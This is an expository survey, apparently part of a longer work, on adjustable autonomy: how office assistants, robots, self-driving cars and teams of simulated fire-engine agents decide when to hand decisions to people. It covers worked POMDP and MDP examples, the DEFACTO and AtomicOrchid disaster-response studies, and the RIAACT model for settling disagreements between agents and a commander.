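A full belief update also allows for changes in the user's state. Suppose an absent user has a 20 percent chance of returning to the desk between one five-minute period and the next. The probability that the user is busy at the start of a period then never falls below 42 percent, however long the silence lasts, so the agent should keep waiting.

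Evidence can also reverse a conclusion. In the example of the user who stays put, a microphone might pick up typing in the office after fifteen minutes. If this happens 80 percent of the time when the user is there and 10 percent of the time when only a colleague is, the probability that the user is busy rises from 25 to 73 percent, so the agent should keep waiting.

### Watching a task approach its deadline

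*Exploiting Belief Bounds* (Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe, 2005) applied POMDPs to software assistants of this kind. Its main example, the *task-management problem*, came from CALO, a project to build a personal assistant that learns. A group has to finish several connected tasks by a deadline, such as those involved in submitting a paper. Each agent watches its user's progress and decides whether to wait, ask the user or reassign the task.

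Varakantham (2007), in *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains*, a doctoral thesis, set out a small version of the problem.

| Part of the model | In the small version |
|---|---|
| State | Progress of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, at one of five decision points |
| Observation | A progress reading, which may be correct or one level too high |
| Actions | Wait, ask the user, reassign the task |
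| Effect of asking | The question disturbs the user, who may or may not answer; an answer tells the agent the exact progress |

Users can also forbid certain actions in certain states, and the model represents this as a reward of minus infinity.

The solution is a tree that gives the next action for every sequence of observations. The agent first waits, then keeps waiting, asks the user or reassigns the task, depending on what it observes. On one branch, for example, it might see no progress, ask the user, still see no progress and then reassign the task.

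Such a policy can account for how people work. If a user does most of their work just before a deadline, a reading of 25 percent halfway through may be no cause for concern. For a user who normally starts early, the same reading may be a good reason to ask.

Gupta and colleagues built a working version for three people, Karen, Ray and Ken, who had to hire a new employee. In their example, Ray has an even chance of finishing a task in one step, and otherwise gets 20 percent of it done. If he says nothing, the agent can't tell whether he has finished. Suppose reassigning a finished task loses 4, leaving an unfinished one with Ray for another step loses 3, and asking loses 1. The expected loss is 2 from reassigning and 1.5 from waiting. Asking lowers the loss to 1 if Ray is certain to answer, but if he stays silent, the agent has lost 1 and still doesn't know whether the task is finished. It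 should therefore ask only if the chance of an answer is above two thirds. Gupta and colleagues showed that the software worked but reported no measurements of whether it helped the team.

### Why an exact plan is hard to compute

The small task-management problem has only 25 states, but an agent could hold infinitely many beliefs about them, and a POMDP policy has to cover every one of those beliefs.

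A solver can compare complete plans instead of going through beliefs one by one, but the number of plans grows extremely fast with the number of decisions. With three actions and five possible observations, there are 729 plans for two decisions, about 6 × 10¹⁴ for three and more than 10³⁷² for five. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

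Most plans are never the best choice, so exact solvers try to discard them early. In the desk-or-away example, let b be the probability that the user is busy. Acting at once is worth 6 whatever b is. Waiting five minutes and then acting is worth 5.25 + 2.25b, and waiting for up to ten minutes is worth about 4.54 + 3.71b. Each plan's value is a straight line when plotted against b, and as with the options in Horvitz's calculation, the solver can discard any plan whose line is never the highest. Acting at once is best when b is below 0.33, waiting five minutes is best between 0.33 and 0.49, and waiting for up to ten is best above 0.49, so the solver keeps all three.

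The solver starts at the deadline and works backwards. At each step it combines the surviving plans into longer ones, then tests which of these are best for at least one belief. Each test requires solving a small optimisation problem, and solving these problems takes much of the computing time.

### Leaving out beliefs that cannot occur

Varakantham and colleagues noticed that solvers were doing much of this work for beliefs an agent could never have. If b can only lie between 0.55 and 0.70 at some point in the example, the agent needs only one of the three plans at that point. The solver can discard the other two, even though each would be best at some other belief.

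In the task-management problem, the pace of work limits which states are possible. Suppose a user starts with 0 or 25 percent of a task done and can advance by at most one level at a time. Progress can't exceed 50 percent at the second decision point or reach 100 percent at the third. A technique called *dynamic states* removes these impossible states from each step, which also makes some readings more informative. A reading of 75 percent at the second point must be one level too high, so the agent knows the true figure is 50.

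*Dynamic beliefs* goes further and limits how probable each state can be. The solver calculates the highest and lowest probability that any possible earlier belief, action and observation could produce. Varakantham showed that the solver can do this in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the number of states.

One range for each state can still be too wide. Say there is at most a 10 percent chance that the user began at 25 percent rather than 0, and that users advance one level with a probability of 30 percent at each step. Readings are equally likely to be correct or one level too high. The probability that true progress has reached 50 percent then depends on the next reading:

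| Reading at the second decision point | Probability that true progress is 50 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 or 25 percent | 0 |
| 50 percent | Between 0 and 8 percent |
| 75 percent | 100 percent |

A single range would have to run from 0 to 100 percent, which rules out nothing. *Dynamic disjunctive beliefs*, a later refinement, keeps a separate range for each combination of action and observation. The solver runs more tests, but each covers a smaller set of beliefs and usually leaves fewer plans. This reduction compounds because fewer plans at one step mean fewer combinations at the step before it.

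These techniques don't make the plan worse as long as the model is right about what can happen. If a user does two levels of work in one evening but the model allows only one, the agent may reach a belief for which the solver has discarded the best plan.

In *Towards Efficient Computation of Quality Bounded Solutions in POMDPs*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and colleagues (2007) saved more time by also accepting a small, controlled loss of quality. Their method, *expected value approximation*, keeps a plan only if it beats the others by more than a margin ε for some belief. The total loss is at most 2 × ε × the number of observations × the number of steps, so with five observations and five steps, a margin of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.5.

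Varakantham tested the methods on ten task-management problems, with a limit of 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours). Two leading exact solvers failed to finish, as did each of the new techniques on its own, with the approximation set to a small margin. When Varakantham combined the approximation with dynamic disjunctive beliefs, planning took less than 100 seconds. On one problem, this combination was 67 times as fast as the approximation with dynamic states and 33 times as fast as the approximation with dynamic beliefs, for the same guarantee.

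A delay of 100 seconds hardly matters for a task that takes days. But the researchers measured only computing time on problems they had set up. They did not test whether a POMDP agent made better decisions for real users than an MDP agent, or whether any gain justified the extra computation.

The main competitors at the time were *point-based* methods, which plan for a sample of beliefs and apply the results to the rest. Their guarantee depends on the gap between the best and worst possible rewards, so it is useless when users can forbid actions at a penalty of minus infinity. On five standard test problems without such penalties, the approximation was faster than a point-based method with the same guarantee, and about 60 times as fast in one case. Yet the point-based method's plans earned more on three of the five problems and tied on a fourth, so a plan can perform much better than its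 guarantee.

### People who can tell a robot where it is

In the task-management problem, the agent is uncertain about its user. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, instead considered a robot that is uncertain about its own position. The robot can ask people in nearby offices where it is, but it decides where to go next. In Cheng and Cohen's hybrid model, this is a partial transfer of control.

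Each person has an *availability*, the chance that they answer, and an *accuracy*, the chance that an answer is right. Someone with an availability of 70 percent and an accuracy of 90 percent gives a correct answer 63 percent of the time, a wrong one 7 percent of the time and none 30 percent of the time. Rosenthal and colleagues treated silence as a separate observation. They also assumed that an unanswered question carries no penalty, because it probably hasn't bothered anyone. This makes it less risky to ask people who are often out.

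In one test problem, a robot has to work out which of two offices it has reached. Its reward is 10 for the right next move, −10 for the wrong one and −1 for an answer. The person in office A answers 70 percent of the time and the person in office B 40 percent, and their answers are always correct. One route leads to A with a probability of 75 percent and otherwise to B. The other route has these probabilities reversed.

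If the robot doesn't ask, either route is worth 5. We calculate that asking raises the value to 6.4 for the route towards A and 8.0 for the route towards B, even though the person in B is less likely to answer. The route towards B gains more because silence there is better evidence of where the robot is. The person in A would probably have answered, so a robot that hears nothing on that route can be 86 percent sure that it is at B. On the route towards A, silence leaves it only 60 percent sure that it is at A.

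In a larger problem, helpful people do affect the robot's route. Rosenthal and colleagues modelled a part of their own building with 37 offices, using data on when people were available. The planned route was longer than necessary because it passed more people who were likely to answer. The researchers expected this to increase the number of successful trips, but they did not report a count.

Their model also differs from the strategies in Electric Elves because the robot doesn't ask the same person again if it gets no answer, on the assumption that the result would be the same. Instead, it takes the best action it can without help. This is reasonable for a robot at the door of an empty office, but less so for a message that the user may read in ten minutes.

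A person may also be present and choose not to help. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (2021) separates a person's general willingness to help, which the robot can't observe, from how busy they are and how often the robot has asked. If someone ignored the robot because they were busy, it can try again later, but if they rarely help anyone, it should ask somebody else.

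### A user whose goal is unknown

An assistant can sometimes learn what it needs without asking. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies a user who is present and whose actions the assistant can see, but whose goal is hidden. For example, when someone clicks through folders to find a file, the assistant uses each click as evidence about the goal and offers shortcuts to the folder they probably want.

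Fern and colleagues proved that planning how to help is, in the worst case, as hard as solving a general POMDP, even though only the user's goal is hidden and it never changes during the task. But the proof relies on users whose actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and Fern and colleagues considered such users unrealistic.

They therefore studied a narrower problem, in which the assistant prepares for one possible next action at each step. It earns a bonus of 1 if the user takes that action and loses nothing otherwise. Preparing for the most likely action given the current belief works well. When the assistant guesses wrong, the user's actual action had a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the true goal at least doubles. With eight equally likely folders, that probability starts at 1/8 and can double only three times before it reaches 1,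 so on average the assistant loses at most three bonuses compared with one that knew the goal from the start. With 1,024 folders, it loses at most ten.

In tests with two game-like tasks and a folder navigator, assistants based on the wider framework substantially reduced users' effort. But the guarantee for the simple rule holds only if wrong help is harmless, as when an assistant offers an unnecessary shortcut that the user can easily ignore. It does not cover an assistant that might wrongly cancel a meeting.

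### A driver who may not be paying attention

A wrong guess about a driver's state can be dangerous. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, considered a car that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones. The driver has to take over before the car reaches any other road.

They modelled the handover as a POMDP. Its state includes the time left, the last message to the driver and the driver's condition, such as whether they are distracted. The car monitors the driver through noisy sensors and chooses which message to send next, becoming more insistent if necessary. If the handover fails, the car pulls over.

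Unlike an agent in Electric Elves, the car can't take control back, because it can't drive on the road ahead. If it waits too long for the driver, it won't have time to stop safely.

Wray and colleagues placed this model inside a second one that chooses the route. The handover model gives the probability that the driver will take over in a given situation, and the route planner uses it to decide whether to rely on a handover. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes but needs a handover that succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a failure adds 40 minutes. Its expected duration is 38 minutes, so a 36-minute route that the car can drive alone is better. If the driver seems alert and the probability of success is 95 percent, the expected duration falls to 32 minutes and the route with the handover is better.

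Splitting the problem also keeps it manageable, because the handover needs decisions from second to second, while the route needs one at each junction. The Recorder (2016) reported that the researchers had tested their work in a driving simulator.

### What newer solvers have changed

Planning only for beliefs that can occur is now standard, although finding those beliefs is still difficult. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019) pointed out that approximate methods may not guarantee safety even when the set of reachable beliefs is known. It proposed calculating an outer boundary for that set, so a designer can check whether any belief inside the boundary is unsafe.

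Recent theoretical work has looked for kinds of POMDP that are easier to solve. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies problems where observations sometimes reveal the true state, much as a user's answer reveals the exact progress of a task. It proves that these problems always have an optimal policy when the aim is to reach a particular kind of belief, such as near certainty. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) approximates the best achievable chance of reaching a goal in another restricted class. The general problem remains hard, but these results can help a designer whose problem has the right structure.

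Another approach is to do the hard computation before the agent is deployed. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) uses planners that reason about beliefs to train agents for robots. The agents can then choose actions without running the full planner each time. The designer can set limits on beliefs as well as on states. For example, a limit might forbid an office assistant to reassign a task unless it is at least 90 percent sure that the work has stalled. The constraints in Electric Elves let a user forbid reassignment only in states that the agent was assumed to recognise.

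## Simulated disaster response and the cost of added human involvement

Electric Elves planned for one decision at a time, but at a large fire many decisions arise together. Each fire engine must be assigned to a fire, and one incident commander, the person in charge of the response, may receive all the requests at once.

Suppose a commander takes 20 seconds to assign an engine. If four requests arrive together, the average wait for an answer is 50 seconds. If twelve arrive together, the average is 130 seconds and the last answer takes four minutes, while the fires keep spreading. The response probability for each decision therefore depends on how many others the agents have handed over. The decisions also affect one another, because two engines may put out a fire that one can't, so the value of sending the second depends on where the first is going. An agent that plans each transfer of control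 separately ignores both effects.

### A commander and a team of fire engines

A group that included Scerri and Tambe built a system called DEFACTO to study this problem. In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues had in mind a disaster in which a missile hits an airliner about to land in Los Angeles and the crash starts fires in several places. They simulated fires in a densely built block of Kobe, Japan, and on the more open campus of the University of Southern California. The aim was to save as many buildings as possible.

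Each simulated fire engine has a *proxy*, a program that coordinates with the other engines' proxies. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005) explained in *The DEFACTO System* that the proxies divide the work by passing tokens, each of which stands for a task. The first proxy to receive a token sets the minimum capability an engine needs for that task. A proxy whose engine meets the minimum can keep the task. If it holds more tasks than its engine can handle, it keeps those that make the best use of the engine and passes on the rest. A proxy can also hand a decision to a person, though proxies make the great majority of decisions themselves.

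The commander uses a display called the Omni-Viewer. One mode shows a flat map and a list of the tasks the agents have handed over. The other shows a three-dimensional model of the scene, which the commander can move through to see what a particular engine faces.

The researchers extended transfer-of-control strategies from a single agent to a team. They used Aₜ to denote a team of agents that tries to make a decision together.

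| Strategy | Who assigns the fire engines |
|---|---|
| Aₜ | The team of agents, without the commander |
| H | The commander, who receives every decision immediately |
| AH | Each agent by itself; it passes on any task it can't perform immediately |
| AₜH | The team of agents; the commander receives a task only if no agent takes it |

The agents in the disaster simulation come first because they can fail, for example when every suitable fire engine is busy, whereas the office agent usually came last because it could always announce something. The AₜH strategy is meant to limit the commander's work to the roles that the whole agent team could not fill.

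### What happened as the team grew

Three volunteers each played the commander in RoboCup Rescue, an existing simulator of a city after a disaster. Schurr and colleagues did not say whether the volunteers had any firefighting experience, or which of the two maps they used. Each volunteer tried each strategy (H, AH and AₜH) three times with each number of fire engines (four, six and ten), for a total of 27 runs of 15 minutes. With two hours of practice, this took about nine hours per person. The volunteers saw only the flat map, so that skill at moving through the three-dimensional model would not affect the results. The researchers counted the buildings saved and compared each average with that of the fully autonomous team.

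| Fire engines | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | Strategies with a commander saved more buildings than full autonomy. AₜH beat H for all three volunteers. |
| 6 | For two of the three volunteers, AH and AₜH saved fewer buildings than they had with four engines. |
| 10 | AH and AₜH recovered from the dip, but for two of the three volunteers full autonomy saved more buildings than any strategy with a commander. |

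The fully autonomous team saved about 50 buildings with four engines and did better each time it got more engines. The researchers therefore attributed the dip at six engines to human involvement. They had expected people to help, because a 2003 study of teams of robots, agents and people by Scerri, Tambe and others had concluded that human involvement always benefits the team. They now called that conclusion preliminary.

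With ten engines, two volunteers did worse than no commander. With six engines, two volunteers did worse than they had with four. Both findings are consistent with the theory of transfer-of-control strategies. If an agent knows how well and how quickly its commander decides, having the commander available can't lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent can always choose to leave the commander out. In the experiment, however, the strategy stayed fixed throughout each run, and the losses came from using a strategy that did not suit the person or the size of the team.

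The experiment had only three volunteers, so it shows that a commander can lower a team's performance but not how often this happens. Each point on the graphs averages only three runs. Every run began with the same fires in the same places, so the volunteers had many chances to learn the scenario. If some combinations of strategy and team size tended to come late in the nine hours, practice would have improved their results.

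### Why the commanders lost ground

The obvious explanation is that one person can't pay attention to ten fire engines. Schurr and colleagues recorded how many assignments each volunteer made. Each cell gives the figures for four, six and ten engines, in that order.

| Volunteer | H | AH | AₜH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91, 92, 154 | 118, 128, 132 | 104, 83, 64 |
| 2 | 138, 129, 180 | 146, 144, 72 | 109, 120, 38 |
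| 3 | 117, 132, 152 | 133, 136, 97 | 116, 58, 57 |

The column for H fits this explanation, because under H the commander makes every assignment. When the team grew from four engines to ten, an increase of 150 percent, the volunteers' assignments grew by only 69, 30 and 30 percent. The second volunteer's assignments per engine fell from about 35 to 18.

The researchers estimated how many engines each volunteer was actually using by dividing the volunteer's assignments by the number that the autonomous team made per engine. The estimate was about the same with six engines as with four. Limited attention can therefore explain why the two extra engines didn't help, but not why they made results worse, since a commander who ignored them would have done as well as before.

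The researchers then assessed the quality of the assignments by the number of engines per fire, since several engines put out a fire faster and more reliably than one. Under AH and AₜH, the volunteers gave about as many orders with a team of six as with a team of four, but the average number of engines per fire was clearly lower.

This is the best-supported explanation of the dip, though it has gaps. The researchers described the number of assignments with six engines as comparable to that with four, but the third volunteer's assignments under AₜH fell by half, from 116 to 58, so giving fewer orders may also have contributed to that volunteer's dip. The data also don't show why anyone spread the engines more thinly, or why the problem eased with ten.

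AₜH reduced the commander's workload, with the volunteers making fewer assignments than under AH in all nine comparisons. But AH sometimes saved more buildings, so overload alone can't explain the results.

The experiment did not test two other plausible explanations. One is that people are slower than software. The researchers built a delay into their mathematical model but did not report how long the volunteers took to answer. The other is that an agent at the fire has better local information than a commander looking at a map. A separate test with 20 people who knew the campus gives this second explanation some indirect support. They assigned engines to two burning buildings using the flat map, then saw the same scene in three dimensions, and 90 percent changed their assignments. The flat map, which was all the three commanders had, evidently left out something the participants thought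 important. However, the test did not measure whether the new assignments were better.

Schurr offered a further explanation in USC Viterbi's *Computer Science Thesis Helps Train Firefighters* (2007). Disagreements between the commander and the agents led to compromise plans, which Schurr said was why people did barely better than large teams of agents, even when the agents' own proposal was not the best. The experiment's results were less favorable to people than this account suggests, since two of the three volunteers did worse than a team of ten agents alone. Later work treated disagreement between people and agents as a planning problem in its own right.

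### Predicting which strategy suits a commander

No strategy was best for every volunteer and every team size, so Schurr and colleagues developed a model for choosing one. It treats all the engines as identical and divides time into rounds. In each round, every active engine completes one task. The team earns points equal to the quality of the decision behind each completed task and loses one point for each task still unfinished.

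In the model, EQₕ is the quality of the commander's decisions, which is assumed to be higher than the agents', and B is a limit on how many engines the commander can use effectively. As the team grows, the number of engines in use approaches B but never reaches it. The commander also starts late, and the team loses one point per task for every round of delay.

In an invented case with 60 tasks, the agents' decisions are worth 10 each and the commander's are worth 14 each. The commander can use three engines when there are four, or four when there are ten, and starts one round late.

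| | Aₜ, 4 engines | H, 4 engines | Aₜ, 10 engines | H, 10 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines in use | 4 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Rounds of work | 15 | 20 | 6 | 15 |
| Quality of all decisions | 600 | 840 | 600 | 840 |
| Loss from unfinished tasks | 420 | 570 | 150 | 420 |
| Loss from the late start | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 180 | 210 | 450 | 360 |

With four engines, the commander's better judgement outweighs the lost time. With ten engines, the commander's decisions are just as good, but six of the engines stand idle under H, so the agents do better alone.

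For AₜH, the model adds the two parts together: the agents work until the commander is ready, and the commander then takes over the remaining tasks. (The printed equation subtracts only one round of completed tasks, so it is exact only if the commander takes over in the second round.)

Schurr and colleagues plotted the predictions for four kinds of commander, combining high or low EQₕ with high or low B. A higher EQₕ makes strategies with a commander improve faster as a small team grows. A higher B lets them keep improving longer before the curve flattens and full autonomy overtakes them. This broadly matches the experiment, in which involving the commander helped when there were four engines, but full autonomy did better with ten for two of the three volunteers.

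The model can't produce the dip at six engines, the most surprising part of the data it was meant to explain. EQₕ is constant across team sizes in the model, and the number of engines in use never falls as the team grows, so adding engines can't lower the total. Yet the researchers traced the dip to a fall in the quality of the volunteers' decisions.

The researchers suggested choosing a strategy by first testing the commander. The commander runs H with about four engines, and comparing the result with the autonomous team's gives an estimate of EQₕ. The higher the estimate, the larger the team in which that commander is still worth involving. Three runs with four engines take only 45 minutes. But the test provides little information about B, because a limit of five engines and a limit of nine may produce similar results with only four engines. A second test with a larger team would help distinguish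 these limits.

### When the aim is to train the commander

Schurr and colleagues also presented DEFACTO as a training tool. When the researchers visited the Los Angeles Fire Department, trainees faced a projected image of the disaster and dictated to an assistant who took notes. Other firefighters came off duty to play their parts by radio from the back of the room. According to USC Viterbi, such exercises occupied dozens of senior staff for hours, and the department put so many trainees into each one that nobody got much practice. DEFACTO used agents in place of the people in supporting roles, so one person could practise alone and compare their decisions with those the agents proposed.

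A trainer has a different goal from a commander at a real fire, and so may choose a different strategy. With ten engines, the second volunteer made 180 assignments under H and only 38 under AₜH, so H gives a trainee almost five times as much practice at assigning engines, even where it saves fewer buildings. A scenario in which extra engines make things worse may also be useful in training, because commanders can discover their limits without anyone getting hurt.

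*Using multiagent teams to improve the training of incident commanders* (Schurr, Patil and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that uses agent teams for this training. The group improved the display and adjusted the difficulty and scale of the exercises in response to feedback from the fire department. The first training exercises suggested that the system could give trainees useful feedback, but they did not show that trainees would command better at a real fire.

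### Supervising a plan instead of making one

Simulated fire engines go where the commander sends them, but people may misunderstand an instruction, be too tired to follow it or prefer another task. In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues argued that simulations that ignore these possibilities are a poor substitute for trials with people. They ran their own trials outdoors.

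The study used AtomicOrchid, a game in which players with smartphones move around a real place while a virtual radioactive cloud spreads over it. Each player is a medic, a soldier, a firefighter or a transporter. For each task, two players with particular roles must meet and then carry an object to a safe zone. Players who receive too much radiation die. A commander at headquarters follows events and can send messages.

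In some trials, a planning agent helped the commander. It worked out who should do which task, and with whom, and sent instructions to the players' phones. The commander could see and override the plan, and players could ask for a different task.

Ramchurn and colleagues modelled the problem as a *multi-agent MDP*, an MDP in which each action combines one action for every member of the team. The number of these joint actions grows quickly with team size. If each of eight players has six options, a single state has about 1.7 million joint actions, and a ninth player raises the number to about 10 million. They treated the state as known because headquarters collected all the information and issued all the instructions.

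This problem is too large to compute a full policy in advance, the way the delay MDP did for each meeting in Electric Elves. The agent instead plans during the game, and only for the current situation. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The agent first assigns tasks to pairs of players, then finds routes that keep them away from dangerous levels of radiation. The plan is approximate but ready in time to be useful.

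With the agent's help, commanders moved into a more supervisory role. Teams that could request plans from the agent completed more tasks and worked more efficiently than teams in which people made all the assignments. Ramchurn and colleagues warned that this flexibility could also lead to poor performance if left unchecked. Each task needs a pair of players, so a player who asks for a new task may leave a partner waiting, and the delay can spread to every later task that involves either of them.

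These results don't necessarily contradict those of DEFACTO, because the two groups made different comparisons. Schurr and colleagues found that adding a commander to a team of agents sometimes reduced performance, while Ramchurn and colleagues found that adding an agent to a team of people improved it. A planning agent can improve on human planning even if the commander's changes make its plans worse. The commander's job also differed. Under H, an engine did nothing until the commander gave an order, so a lapse of attention left it idle. In AtomicOrchid, the agent's plan went ahead unless someone intervened.

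### Recent tests of one person with many agents

Researchers now face the same problem with drones and with AI systems that write software. One response is to put another agent between the person and the team. *OrchVis* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the effort of directly coordinating groups of agents grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. It proposes an orchestrating agent that supervises the others and summarises their work, so that the person can decide on strategy without managing the details. This is an attempt to raise B in Schurr and colleagues' model.

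*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested a less drastic change. Human operators supervised several drones searching for targets, with or without an agent that recommended what to do next. With the advice, they found 20 percent more targets and thought they could manage 7.5 drones on average, compared with 6.8 without it. The evidence for both differences is fairly weak. The p-values were about 0.04 in one-sided tests, which count only improvements, and neither result would reach the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The advice also gave operators something to attend to besides the drones' alerts.

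*ParallelPilot* (2026) found a larger effect in an experiment with AI coding agents. People supervised several agents working in parallel on six software tasks, with and without a tool that helped them coordinate and monitor the work. With the tool, they completed an average of 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2 and finished in just under 14 minutes, about two and a half minutes sooner. They also expected to be able to supervise 1.4 more agents comfortably in future. But their ratings of how well they could steer the agents and how much control they had rose only slightly, and these increases could be due to chance.

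Both experiments compared people who had help with people who did not. This comparison suits someone designing a supervisor's tools, but it can't reveal a loss like the one in DEFACTO, which Schurr and colleagues found only because they also tested the agents with nobody in charge.

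## Disagreement between human and agents, and actions that can be broken off

In a transfer-of-control strategy, a person's answer is final. H(5)A covers what the agent should do if its user doesn't answer, but not if the answer looks like a mistake. Scerri and colleagues could allow for mistakes by giving a person's decisions a lower average quality, but the agent still had to follow each decision it received.

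This does little harm when users decide about their own meetings. At a large fire, the commander has the wider view, but the agents on the fire engines may know more about the building in front of them. In the DEFACTO tests, a commander's involvement sometimes lowered the team's results. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) later argued that a team of agents should neither accept nor reject a person's decisions blindly. Their model, RIAACT (Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time), lets the agents use some of the time before a deadline to try to settle a disagreement.

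### Adding disagreement to the model

The model covers one team decision, such as how to divide six fire engines among several fires. Once one side has decided, the model has one state for when the other side agrees and another for when it disagrees.

| State | Available actions |
|---|---|
| The agents have control | Decide, or transfer control to the commander |
| The commander has control | Decide, or transfer control to the agents |
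| The agents have decided and the commander agrees | Carry out the decision |
| The agents have decided and the commander disagrees | Resolve the disagreement, or carry out the decision |
| The commander has decided and the agents agree | Carry out the decision |
| The commander has decided and the agents disagree | Resolve the disagreement, or carry out the decision |
| Finished | None |

*Resolving* is an attempt to turn a disputed decision into an agreed one. The researchers deliberately left open how the two sides would do this. The model includes only the attempt's uncertain duration and the team's gain from agreement. It measures rewards in buildings saved, out of ten at risk.

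| Who decided | Reward if the other side agrees | Reward if the other side disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | 10 | 7.5 |
| Agents | 6 | 5 |

(The 2008 paper prints 6 instead of 10, which would give the team a reason to prefer disagreement. A longer paper by the same researchers in 2009 has 10.)

The team earns a reward only if it carries out the decision before the deadline, when the fires spread out of control. With these numbers, even a disputed decision by the commander saves more buildings than an agreed decision by the agents, so the agents gain nothing by replacing a decision the commander has already made. Their only reason to object is the chance of an agreed decision by the commander, which saves 2.5 more buildings.

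All six agents might notice the same problem and raise it at once. To prevent this, they treat the policy as a shared plan. An agent that detects a disagreement commits the whole team to resolving it, and the agents tell one another when they have succeeded or can no longer succeed. This approach also avoids the heavy computation needed to plan jointly for six decision-makers.

### Why time steps cause trouble

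The right action can change within seconds. In one policy that Schurr and colleagues computed, a commander who has control should try to make the decision if more than 3.6 seconds remain, and otherwise hand it to the agents, who decide faster but less well. An MDP with five-second steps can't represent this limit, and using steps of a tenth of a second would increase the number of states from seven to 1,400 over a 20-second period.

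That is only half as many as in the delay MDP, but the number grows quickly if the agents can abandon an action partway through. The state must then include how long the action has lasted, because a discussion that usually takes nine seconds is more likely to end in the next second if it has already lasted eight. With 200 time steps, there are about 20,000 combinations of time spent and time left for each such action.

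A *time-dependent MDP* avoids the steps. In *Exact Solutions to Time-Dependent MDPs*, Boyan and Littman (2000) gave each action in each state a curve of its value over time. The agent takes the action whose curve is highest at that moment, so the best action can change where two curves cross. In their example of a commuter in heavy traffic, heading for the station is best shortly before a train leaves, if the commuter can still catch it.

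They tested the method on planning a telescope's observations for one night. With 100 possible targets, it used 101 states and took 17.9 seconds, while an equally precise grid of time steps needed 131,300 states and 154.1 seconds. On the much smaller commuting problem, the grid was slightly faster. The exact method could only handle actions whose durations came from a list of possible values, not from a continuous range.

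RIAACT used a later method from *A Fast Analytical Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Real-Valued Resources* (Marecki, Koenig and Tambe, 2007). It approximates each duration by a chain of stages, each equally likely to end at any moment. In the paper's example, a Mars rover can collect rocks at three sites but has to return to its base before a deadline. The rover should visit the first site if it has more than 0.8 time units left, and otherwise go straight back. A model with steps of one time unit would miss this threshold, and steps of a hundredth of a unit would turn five states into 2,000. The method took 2 milliseconds to find a plan within 1 percent of the best possible value, while the leading alternative took 1,000.

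The rover couldn't turn back once it had set off for a site. Similarly, agents in the first version of RIAACT had to finish discussing a decision once they had started, even if the deadline passed first.

### When to stop arguing

In their 2009 paper, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe extended time-dependent MDPs with *interruptible actions*, which an agent can abandon at any moment. ("Interruption" has another meaning in research on safety. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), for example, a supervisor temporarily overrides the actions of an unmanned aircraft and later hands authority back.)

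Suppose the commander has made a decision that the agents dispute. The agents can carry it out at once and save 7.5 buildings, or try to resolve the disagreement and save 10. In this simplified example, carrying out a decision takes exactly one second. A discussion takes nine seconds on average and is equally likely to end in any second.

| Seconds left | Carry out the decision at once | Discuss without being able to stop | Discuss, but stop with one second left |
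|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 7.8 |

If the agents can't break off a discussion, the team gets nothing when it overruns, so they should start one only if it has at least a 75 percent chance of ending in time, which requires about 13.5 seconds. If they can break it off, they lose nothing by starting, because when one second is left they abandon the discussion and carry out the commander's original decision.

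The best moment to stop depends on how predictable the remaining work is. Schurr and colleagues assumed that carrying out a decision takes half a second on average but can take much longer. Under that assumption, we calculate that the agents should stop about two seconds before the deadline, because by then the growing risk of finishing too late outweighs the chance that the commander will agree in the next moment.

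A more general form of this rule appears in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for learning and planning with actions that last many steps. The agent breaks off its current course of action when continuing is worth less than the best alternative. It can check this at every step, or less often to save computation. But an agent that checks every five seconds may miss a two-second limit, which is the same problem as with time steps.

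Breaking off an action can also waste work. Under one decision rule in *Engagement Process* (2026), a simulated patrol ignores alarms it can't reach in time. If it is only travelling when an alarm sounds, it responds immediately, because it has no partly finished job to lose. Otherwise, unless the alarm is very urgent, it first checks whether it can finish its current job and still arrive in time. In RIAACT, an unfinished discussion has no value, so the agents have no reason to continue once the chance of agreement is too small.

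### Results with a simulated commander

Schurr and colleagues computed policies for a case in which a discussion takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. When the commander disputes the agents' decision, resolving the disagreement is worthwhile only if at least 14.8 seconds remain, or at least 5.2 seconds if the agents can break off the discussion.

The first figure follows from the rewards. An agreed decision by the agents saves six buildings and a disputed one saves five, so a discussion the agents can't stop must have a five-in-six chance of ending in time. It reaches that chance after 13.8 seconds, and the team also needs time to carry out the decision. The second figure is above zero for the same reason, and because such a discussion rarely ends within the first few seconds.

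Schurr and colleagues then ran the DEFACTO simulator with six fire engines and a simulated commander. In each test, the commander had just made a decision that the agents disputed, with 8.7 seconds left. The 2008 tests used five average discussion lengths, from three to twelve seconds, with 50 runs for each. On average, raising the disagreement was useful in half of the cases. They compared RIAACT with agents that always accepted the commander's decision and agents that always rejected it. RIAACT saved more buildings than either, though its advantage shrank as discussions grew longer.

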